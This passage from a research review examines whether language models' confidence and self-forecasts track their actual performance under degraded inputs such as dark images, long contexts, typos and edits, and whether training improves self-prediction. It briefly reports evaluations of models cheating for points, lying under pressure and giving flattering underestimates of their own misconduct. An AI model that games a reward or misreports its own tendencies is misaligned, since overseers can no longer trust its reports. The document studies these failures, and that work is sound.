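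None of these tests shows whether current models become less confident when their visual input is poor. Kelly and colleagues come closest, because they recorded how often a wrong answer included doubt or an alternative. Anthropic's models included one or the other in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. But the researchers did not label the right answers in the same way, so the figures can't show whether models express doubt more often when they are wrong.

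The missing figure, how often the model expresses doubt in its right answers, greatly affects how useful that doubt is as a warning. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 70 are wrong, and expresses doubt in 39% of the wrong ones, or about 27. If it also expresses doubt in 3% of its right answers, about half of its doubtful answers are wrong, so the doubt is a useful warning. If it expresses doubt in 39% of its right answers, only 7% of its doubtful answers are wrong, the same as for all its answers.

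Developers could publish such comparisons alongside their accuracy scores. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for benchmark results to routinely include measures of calibration. They also argue that tests which score answers only as right or wrong encourage overconfidence, because a model can earn a point by guessing but not by admitting uncertainty.

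*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, tested recent commercial models on undamaged questions of varying difficulty. On average, the models' stated confidence was higher than their accuracy. They were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so their confidence varied less than their accuracy. The same was true of Qwen2-VL between normal and very dark photographs. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates, which is a reason to repeat the image experiments with them.

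### Long documents

Input length is one of the easiest conditions to measure for language models. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested open models on questions about collections of documents. A program generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers were known. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss of accuracy across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points, and the largest was 28.3. One very weak model improved slightly, probably by chance.

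Some questions were about people or things that did not appear in the documents. The correct response was to say that the information was missing, and Roig counted any specific answer as a fabrication. The fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models as the documents got longer. Roig did not measure confidence, but these questions test something close to it, because a model that responds to a lack of evidence should decline to answer.

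Performance at one length also may not predict performance at the next. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 lost only 3.2 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the smallest loss of any model. But its accuracy fell from 83% at 128,000 tokens to 57% at 200,000, where it fabricated answers to 47% of the questions about missing things. A condition report based only on tests up to 128,000 tokens would have listed it as the model least affected by longer documents.

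Longer collections contain more documents to compare, so part of the loss may come from harder questions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separated length from difficulty by adding irrelevant text to short problems. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out the relevant passage exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy had fallen by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers added only blank spaces. The study did not measure confidence, and the models it tested are now old.

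*Reasoning Shift* (2026) measured confidence by interrupting a model's reasoning and having it choose a level, from "no chance" upwards. The model chose the highest level more often when the prompt contained extra context than when it contained the problem alone. The paper doesn't check confidence against accuracy, so some of the increase could be justified. Still, if a model's confidence rises as irrelevant material accumulates, it gives the user no warning that the longer input may be hurting performance.

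### Long searches and unnecessary doubt

The pattern is different when a model fills the context with its own work. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models as agents that search for an answer over many steps. They sorted outcomes by whether the agent gave up, answered with unresolved doubt, answered confidently, or ran out of context space or turns. As searches grew longer, accuracy fell sharply, confident wrong answers became less common, and the agents mostly gave up or gave wrong answers with unresolved doubt.

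This doubt helped identify wrong answers. Xia and colleagues ran several search attempts for each question and discarded those in which the agent ended in doubt or gave up. On one difficult test, a majority vote among all of Qwen3.5's attempts was right 52.7% of the time, while a vote among only the remaining attempts was right 62.3%.

GLM-4.7 was tested in both Roig's study and this one. With long documents, it often fabricated answers about things that weren't in them. As a search agent, it gave up or gave a wrong answer with low confidence in 58% of its searches on the same difficult test. This is probably because a search agent's context includes a record of its failed attempts, while long documents contain no evidence that the model is failing. When Xia and colleagues compared GLM-4.7's searches of similar length, those with more unproductive steps generally ended in one of these two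 ways more often. Among searches with a similar share of unproductive steps, longer ones also did so more often.

Searches are often long because the question is hard, so doubt in long searches may reflect difficulty more than length. But the agents also gave up on questions they answered correctly in at least 80% of their other attempts. Prompting them to continue barely helped. For GLM-4.7 on the difficult test, the share of searches that ended with the agent giving up or with a wrong answer the agent doubted fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

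Models can also give up because they misjudge the length of a task. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested six models from 2025 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. The longest solution takes 4,095 moves. Every problem fitted within the models' token limits, but the models abandoned some on the grounds that the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 11% of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

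When such worries appeared in the reasoning, the models overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%. Otherwise, they underestimated them by 19%. A model may therefore refuse a long task it could have completed, so its answer rate can fall more than its ability does.

### Typing errors, rewording and irrelevant text

Small changes to a text usually have much smaller effects than darkness or great length. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, measured both the accuracy of six open models and the quality of their probabilities. They added typing errors to 4,200 French questions, or removed accents or apostrophes, at two intensities. At the higher intensity, typing errors and accent removal each affected about 10% of the words, and apostrophe removal about 5%. The models assigned a probability to each possible answer.

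Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points at the higher intensity. Typing errors reduced it most, by up to 4 points. The predicted probabilities also got worse in all six models, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities did not consistently worsen less.

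Calibration error hardly changed, as the table shows for four of the models. The last column gives the calibration error on the altered text after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted only on unaltered text:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, altered | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 4.7 points | 5.6 points | 2.4 points |
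| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 80.0% | 3.8 points | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 24.0 points | 24.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 78.0% | 16.4 points | 16.6 points | 3.1 points |

Temperature scaling had failed on dark photographs but worked here, probably because the French edits barely changed accuracy, so a correction that suited the original text still suited the altered text. In Ferdous's test on dark photographs, accuracy fell by 77 points. An engineer needs to find out how much accuracy changes in a new condition before relying on such a correction there.

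Although average calibration error changed little, calibration changed more in some confidence ranges. When Qwen3-14B gave an answer a probability between 40% and 50%, its average confidence was about 46% on both the original and the most heavily altered text, but its accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. A user who set a confidence threshold in that range for accepting answers would have accepted many more wrong answers than expected.

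A spelling checker can repair some of the damage before the text reaches the model. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, it restored 0.2 to 0.9 points of accuracy at the higher intensity, and temperature scaling then improved the probabilities further. A photograph too dark to contain the missing detail can't be repaired this way.

Rewording is a different kind of change, and the evidence on current models covers only accuracy, not confidence. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of single questions correctly, but it got all four versions right, four times each, in only 63.0% of the groups of four. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 92.4%. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one version, often the same one as other models. In one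 group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, and the other three caused very few errors.

Irrelevant text affects models much less uniformly. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four tests. Some questions became harder and others easier, but these changes mostly cancelled out, so GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any test. On the worst-affected tenth of questions in one science test, accuracy fell by an average of 12 points for GPT-5.5 and 53 points for Mistral Large 3.

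For two of the tests, the researchers published correlations showing whether the same questions improved or worsened in different models. These averaged zero, so on average one model's new mistakes did not help predict another's. Neither a general warning about irrelevant text nor a report of the average loss would identify the affected questions.

A model's uncertainty before its input changes gives a partial warning of the effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this uncertainty from repeated attempts at each question without the extra text, and it was highest when a model was right about half the time. It correlated modestly (0.21) with how much the extra text changed performance, but did not predict whether the text would help or hurt. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in French, where correct answers were most likely to become wrong if the model's two highest probabilities had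 been close together. When a text contains many typing errors, a user could first check the answers with the smallest gap between those probabilities.

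## Can a language model say in advance where it will do badly?

A small gap between a model's two highest probabilities is a sign that a particular answer may be wrong, but it is available only after the model has read the question. Someone choosing a model for chemistry problems or badly scanned invoices needs a forecast for that whole kind of input beforehand. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model. Blandfort and Pawar tested how useful such forecasts are, using their generic control to check whether a forecast is specific to the model or applies to AI in general.

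### Scoring a forecast against what the model does

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations. One measured accuracy on exam questions, and the other eight measured conduct, such as demographic bias, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, cheating for points, and lying under pressure. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries from six labs.

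Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in to users, each condition is an academic subject, and its measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero. Llama-3.3-70B scored zero on this test because it predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject.

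The measured rates depend partly on chance, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling, and they estimated it by simulating repeated measurements. They chose their prompts on one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the remaining conditions once. Nine of their 13 expectations held, one held partly, and three failed.

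The table gives the average correlation across the evaluations, and the correlation for accuracy by subject:

| Basis of the forecast | All evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| A description, with the question about the model itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| A description, with the question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| A choice between two described conditions | +0.22 | +0.29 |
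| The model's own results in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| The same results, read by a different model | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| The exact test questions, about the model itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The exact test questions, about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models' measured results, without asking anyone | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Models made better forecasts when they had more information, but asking them specifically about themselves did not help. When a model saw the exact test questions, its forecasts scored +0.24 when they were about itself and +0.28 when they were about "capable AI agents in general", a difference that could be due to chance. Its forecasts about itself also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27). Even when a model had its own past results, Claude Sonnet 4 made better forecasts from the same record than the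 model did.

Frontier models' self-reports were not clearly better than those of the smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, they scored 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible.

Blandfort and Pawar think the models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

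### A flattering bias

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models did predict lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 when they saw the exact questions. It was largest for cheating for points, where forecasts were 31 percentage points too high for AI in general and 2 too low for the model itself.

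So a more flattering forecast can also be more accurate. But on average, self-reports from a description understated the measured rates by 19 points, and those about misuse under pressure by 42. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two kinds of question after they saw the test results, so it describes these data but doesn't confirm a prediction.

The shift went the other way for accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on a model. From a description alone, models predicted accuracy 7 points higher for themselves than for AI in general. Both forecasts were too low, by 8 points for themselves and 15 for AI in general.

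### Hard subjects are mostly hard for every model

Of the nine evaluations, the accuracy evaluation is the closest to a condition report. It covers 57 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and Blandfort and Pawar scored the forecasts on 23 of them. The squared correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. Other models' results account for about 69% of the variation in accuracy between subjects, a model's forecast from the exact questions for about 18%, and its forecast from a description for less than 1%.

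The estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to one model comes from comparing the correlation with other models' results, r, with the noise ceiling, c:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

If r is 0.83 and the ceiling is 0.85, the share is 1 − 0.95, or about 5%. Other models' results therefore predict almost as well as any predictor could, leaving little for self-knowledge to add. On the evaluation of rule-breaking by an airline's customer service agent, the share was about 97%, so self-knowledge could have added far more.

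A model with no self-knowledge could thus forecast its weak subjects well if it knew which subjects are hard for language models. The models did not show this knowledge when asked about themselves (+0.06) or about AI in general (+0.10). They did better when choosing between two subjects (+0.29), so they may know more about how the subjects rank than their percentages show.

The exact questions helped more than any description did. Their use is limited, though, because a model that reads a question can start working out the answer, so its forecast becomes something like the confidence it would give alongside that answer. A user would also need the questions in advance.

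In an earlier round, Blandfort and Pawar asked each of the six smaller models about the others by name. The other five all predicted Llama-3.3-70B's strong and weak subjects better than it did (correlations between 0.29 and 0.50, compared with 0.07 for its own predictions). Across all six, the models predicted each other about as well (+0.15) as they predicted themselves (+0.16).

The comparison with other models' results puts the forecasts at some disadvantage. Every model answered the same 20 questions in each subject, so the other models' results also reflect how hard those questions were. A model given only the subject name, such as college physics, can't take this into account. The shared questions may also make the model-specific share look smaller than it is.

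*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also used MMLU subjects, asking 18 models to estimate their accuracy in each of 20. All nine models with accuracy above 90% underestimated their accuracy on average, GPT-5.5 by 6 points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 23 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 68. Weaker models more often overestimated theirs. Qwen2.5-7B, which was 61% accurate, did so by 25 points.

These averages are more informative than the study's results for individual subjects, because each scored session had at most 50 questions across 20 subjects. With only two or three questions per subject, a model's measured accuracy in a subject could easily be 50% or 100% by luck.

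When Yin and colleagues supplied the true accuracy figures, all 18 models repeated them correctly. A developer could therefore get a model to report accurately which conditions degrade its performance by giving it its test results, but the model would only be repeating someone else's measurements.

### Training on a model's own record

Developers could also try to train a model on its own record. Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on its own past behaviour. A typical training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct response was the measured rate. After training, the models predicted this tendency much better, including for kinds of question left out of the training.

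But the training also changed the tendency. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often each model agreed with a statement when agreeing meant answering "yes" rather than "no". Training changed this figure by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 points in Gemma-4-31B. Llama's self-description therefore partly described its behaviour before training. A second round of training on the new behaviour could shift it again.

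The improvement also did not extend to other forecasts. After this training, the correlation between Gemma's predicted and measured accuracy by subject went from +0.23 to +0.20. In a separate experiment, training Llama to predict features of its next response, such as the second word, raised its accuracy on that task from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its self-reports barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Predicting one response seems to be a different skill from knowing how often something happens across many responses. Narrow predictions, such as whether a given edit to a prompt will change the answer, may be easier to learn.

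### Predicting success on programming tasks

Models forecast their performance somewhat better on single tasks than on whole subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task before attempting it. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake.

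Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance, giving higher estimates of success on average to the ones they could solve. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at this. Among the Claude models, though, those with greater general capability were less overconfident and ranked the tasks better.

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether experience would help. Models received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each offer. A correct solution earned $1 and a failure cost $1. Half of the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting every offer or declining every offer would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

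When a success earns as much as a failure loses, a job is worth accepting if its chance of success is above 50%, so a model that estimates 70% for every job will accept them all and break even. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so it was mainly the estimates that cost them money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth offer and became profitable, although it did not get better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

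The researchers drew these jobs from 271 tasks that all the models in the original group had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. General knowledge of which tasks are hard for language models would have been enough to earn the full 50 cents. As with exam subjects, this required no knowledge specific to the model being tested.

In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on those they went on to fail, so their estimates separated the two groups better early in the work than late. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became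 substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

The newest of these models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. The researchers switched off reasoning in the first two experiments because a model that could reason might have solved the task before estimating its chances of success.

### Coding agents that judge their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder programming tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. A second copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success at several points, including before the work began, when it could read the existing code but not run it, and after the work was finished, when it could inspect the proposed change. In another version, the prompt told the second copy to look for bugs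 before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

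The second copy had more evidence because it saw the finished work, but its estimates separated successes from failures no better than before, and perhaps slightly worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant.

Looking for bugs brought the estimates closer to the true success rates for all three models, although Gemini's were still 40 points too high. However, a model could lower its estimates without identifying which tasks it had failed. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on tasks it had solved and 12 points on tasks it had failed, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked as well. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on solved ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that Gemini and Claude found some real bugs,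 but again the sample is too small to be sure.

Falling confidence during the work was also a poor sign of failure. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its true success rate of 27%, and it fell by similar amounts on successes and failures. The Claude models in the study by Barkan and colleagues became more confident as they worked, but they were estimating their own success, while here a separate copy reviewed the unfinished work. Whether the estimate comes from the working model or a separate copy may therefore matter as much as which model is used.

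### Forecasting the effect of a blurred image

Conditions such as fog or blur make the evidence in a photograph worse without changing the question, whereas a different subject area or difficulty level changes the question. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, appear to be the first to have asked models how much a range of such conditions would lower their accuracy. They tested 27 open vision-language models and six commercial ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

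The researchers reduced the resolution of the images that came with the questions in steps, to as little as 1/32 of the original width and height. They also added blur, compression, noise or patches that hid part of the picture. In counting questions, they varied the number of objects. For each condition, the model saw three example questions with their images and predicted how many of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly. The researchers then compared the predicted loss of accuracy with the measured loss.

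The open models made large errors in both directions:

- **More objects to count.** All 27 predicted too small a loss, and 22 expected to do about as well with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three.
- **Blur.** Of the 25 models with usable replies, 24 expected to lose accuracy, but 23 expected to lose too much.
- **Hidden parts.** Here 23 of the 25 expected a loss, and 18 overestimated it.

Many of the overestimates came from models that predicted their accuracy would fall to zero. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy can't normally fall below the level of guessing, which is 25% with four options. A model that assumes it will answer wrongly whenever it can't see will make this mistake even if it correctly judges how much the blur hides.

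In every condition, the average loss of the other open models predicted nearly every model's loss better than the model's own forecast did. Open models' forecasts were typically much less accurate than this average across resolution, blur, compression, noise and hidden parts. Commercial models came closer to matching it. On blur, compression, noise and hidden parts, GPT-6.1 Terra's predicted losses were 2 points further from the truth than the average and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 3 points further, compared with 15 for the open models. On counting, the average was a poor forecast for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which remained far more accurate than other models when there were many objects.

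Kim and Moon also asked about kinds of visual task, such as reading text or judging depth. The open models' forecasts identified the harder of two kinds 52% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and predicting from the other models' average accuracy was right 94% of the time. When the researchers asked a model directly which of the two it would do better on, it chose correctly only 42% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall accuracy closely, at 86% against an actual 87%, but it expected to do worst at finding details in large images, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%.

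These forecast errors would matter to a user who accepts a small loss of accuracy for a smaller, cheaper image and lets the model choose the size. The open models' choices were on average 1.6 quality levels away from the best one, compared with 0.8 for choices based on other models' accuracy losses.

Training models on their own past results mostly corrected their estimates of overall accuracy. Three models had overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. After training, their estimates were within about 2 points of their actual accuracy on kinds of task left out of the training. But when two of these kinds were compared, the models identified the easier one only 48% to 68% of the time. Training on another model's results worked about as well.

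Token probabilities from a model's answers were a better signal than its forecasts. Kim and Moon gave each model five questions of the same kind, without telling it whether its answers were right, and averaged the token probabilities. After removing what other models' accuracy would already predict, they checked whether the remainder matched the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. The correlation was +0.26 for the token probabilities. It was +0.12 for the forecasts made beforehand, too low to rule out chance, and +0.13 for the confidence that models stated straight after answering. The token probabilities also correlated with how much each model's performance fell at lower resolution (+0.23). A correlation of 0.26 is weak, but the method needed only five unlabelled questions, and a developer could use more.

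### Context length, language and precision

No published study appears to have asked language models to rank context lengths or languages by their effect on accuracy and checked the ranking against measurements. Researchers have already measured these effects many times, so such a study would mainly need to ask the model how they apply to itself and ask it the same question about AI in general.

A model may be unable to detect a condition inside the computer, such as the lower numerical precision that results from quantization. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) found that language models are largely unaware of the precision they run at. With a trained add-on, two model families identified which of nine number formats was in use 99.9% and 98.9% of the time. The add-on lets a model detect the condition, and the paper proposes judging how the condition affects the model's abilities as the next step.

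An answer based on language models in general might be fairly accurate here, as it is for exam subjects. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports that different models tend to lose their abilities in a similar order when someone compresses or disturbs them. Users could then decide which abilities to check first from a list based on other models.

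A model that says it does worse on longer inputs would often be right, but this general rule misses exceptions and differences between models. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) measured how accurately models checked claims against evidence buried in 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of text. Accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, but two Qwen3 models did worse at 4,000 tokens than at 8,000. A user deciding whether to split a 4,000-token document for one of those models would need to know about that dip. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with made-up words, the harm to GPT-5.4's worst-affected answers kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100 tokens.

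## Can training make a model better at predicting what changes its answers?

A forecast that predicts a dip like the one at 4,000 tokens has to be specific to the model, but training on a model's own record did not improve its forecasts of accuracy by subject. Researchers have had more success with the narrower question of whether a particular change to the input will change a particular answer. Typing errors, extra context and blur are also changes to an input, so a model that could answer this question well would be partly able to report which conditions degrade its performance.

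### The case for introspection

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained GPT and Llama models to predict features of their own responses. For example, they quoted the start of a sentence and asked the model what the second character of its continuation would be. The model had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The researchers found the true answer by giving the model the same text in a separate conversation. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds of text left out of the training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

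A model could learn this from the examples alone, so Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same records of the first. If the records contained everything useful, the two should have done equally well:

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

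Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from a Claude model, with no new questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers interpret these results as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model can access facts about itself that an outsider with the same records can't.

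The result applied to short, simple responses. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review they would write. A model's advantage in predicting itself also disappeared when the question was whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, which is the test closest to a condition report. Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's records, predicted them with 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

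Later work has also questioned the interpretation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better, but doubts that they do so by monitoring their own processing. It cites an argument that models are better at predicting whatever resembles them, and nothing resembles a model more than itself. Other tests found no advantage. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that, to count as introspecting, a model should have to beat another model given the same information, and tests this with sampling temperature. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judge their own temperature no better than they judge another model's.

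### Measuring whether an edit changes the answer

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, set aside the question of where a model's self-knowledge comes from. They count a self-report as correct if it matches what the model does, even if the model worked it out from general knowledge of language models. Their main test has three steps:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and on an edited version, usually several times each, and note the most common answer to each.
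2. Record "yes" if the two answers differ and "no" if they match.
3. In a separate conversation, show the model both prompts and ask whether the edit would change its answer.

One example is a school arithmetic problem that asks for the combined weight of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. The edit adds a remark in brackets that the dataset records Alex's weight as 497 pounds. When asked beforehand, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all predicted that they would do what a careful solver would do, which is to ignore the remark, rely on the arithmetic and give the same answer. But with the remark, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. Only Claude Opus 4.7's prediction was right, since it changed its answer in just 3 of 10 trials.

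Raw accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer on 5% of items, a model that always predicts "no" scores 0.95 without knowing anything about individual items. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract what a trivial guesser would earn:

skill = score − score of the best trivial guesser

The guesser always gives the more common answer to yes-or-no questions and the average to questions that ask for a probability. When edits change 5% of answers, always saying "no" has a skill of zero. Over 100 items, a model that spots two of the five changes and raises one false alarm gets 96 right, for a skill of 0.01. If edits changed half the answers, the guesser would score 0.50, and a model that scored 0.80 would have a skill of 0.30.

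When changes are rare, even a perfect model scores low. In the 5% case, its skill would be only 0.05. The guesser is given the model's true overall rate of change, but the model is not. A model that can identify sensitive items may therefore still score below zero if it predicts far too many changes.

### Results for 18 models

The full benchmark has nine tasks, including estimating the chance of a correct answer and choosing which of three edits would have the most effect. The questions come from four existing collections on mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. When comparing 18 models, Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once to limit cost, so random variation probably accounts for some of the recorded changes.

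DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at +0.147. Models that are stronger overall did not consistently score higher. On the yes-or-no question about edits, some small and mid-sized models showed more skill than several frontier models. The wording of the questions made little difference, as three alternative versions changed the average raw score of six frontier models by at most 0.02.

The errors often resemble the one about Alex's weight. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to identify which part of a prompt most affected its answer to a puzzle about working time. It chose an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. But it had ignored that instruction in all five trials, and removing it didn't change the answer. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed the answer every time.

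### What reinforcement learning improved

To create training data, Zeng and colleagues took questions from about 100 public datasets, excluding the four used in the benchmark. A second model proposed edits that looked harmless but might change the answer, or looked important but might not. The researchers ran the target model on each edited question and used the measured outcome as the label. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. A correct prediction earned 1 point, and a readable reply in the required format earned another 0.5.

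The table shows the skill of three models before and after training on a mixture of all the tasks. The averages for the first seven tasks are calculated from the published figures:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change the answer? | −0.107 → −0.003 | −0.068 → −0.089 | +0.082 → −0.027 |
| How likely is it to change the answer? | −0.110 → −0.015 | −0.069 → −0.073 | −0.048 → −0.040 |
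| How likely is a correct answer? | −0.048 → +0.026 | −0.028 → −0.003 | +0.012 → −0.044 |
| What confidence did the model give earlier? | −0.261 → −0.097 | −0.081 → −0.056 | −0.222 → −0.034 |
| Which of three edits has most effect? | −0.058 → +0.112 | +0.073 → +0.111 | +0.055 → +0.074 |
| Which part of the prompt has most effect? | −0.026 → −0.018 | +0.030 → +0.041 | +0.032 → +0.102 |
| How often will a given feature appear? | −0.116 → −0.006 | +0.050 → +0.056 | −0.103 → −0.037 |
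| **Average of these seven** | −0.104 → 0.000 | −0.013 → −0.002 | −0.027 → −0.001 |
| Predict the full output | +0.174 → +0.236 | +0.489 → +0.447 | +0.341 → +0.483 |
| Write an edit that changes the answer | +0.492 → +0.591 | +0.572 → +0.642 | +0.570 → +0.661 |
| **Average of all nine** | −0.007 → +0.092 | +0.108 → +0.120 | +0.080 → +0.127 |

Training raised every model's average skill across the nine tasks, but the last two tasks have no trivial guesser to subtract, so any success on them counts as skill. On the other seven, training brought all three models only to almost exactly the guesser's level. On the question of whether an edit would change the answer, all three models' skill was still below zero after training, and two of them did worse than before.

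Part of the improvement also came from fewer unreadable replies, which the benchmark counts as failures. The untrained models often ran out of space before answering. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 88% of the gain in raw score for Qwen, which gained the least of the three models, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS.

Some of the learning carried over between tasks. Training Llama only to identify the most influential part of a prompt raised its skill at choosing among three edits from −0.058 to +0.148, more than training on that choice directly did. Training on long conversations, where the model predicted how a judge would rate its conduct after an edit, helped Llama and GPT-OSS on the benchmark but hurt Qwen. Teaching Llama to imitate correct replies, instead of rewarding it for them, lowered its average skill, partly because the model produced gibberish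 on unfamiliar tasks.

Zeng and colleagues also had trained models predict one another. Qwen, the stronger model, could outperform Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour, which would be unexpected if self-prediction relied on privileged access. But Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other could, with skills of 0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's behaviour and 0.125 against 0.085 for GPT-OSS's. The comparison with Llama is hard to interpret because Llama started with much less skill, but the mixed results suggest that general ability matters at least as much as being the model whose behaviour is predicted.

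### Training on naturally occurring mistakes

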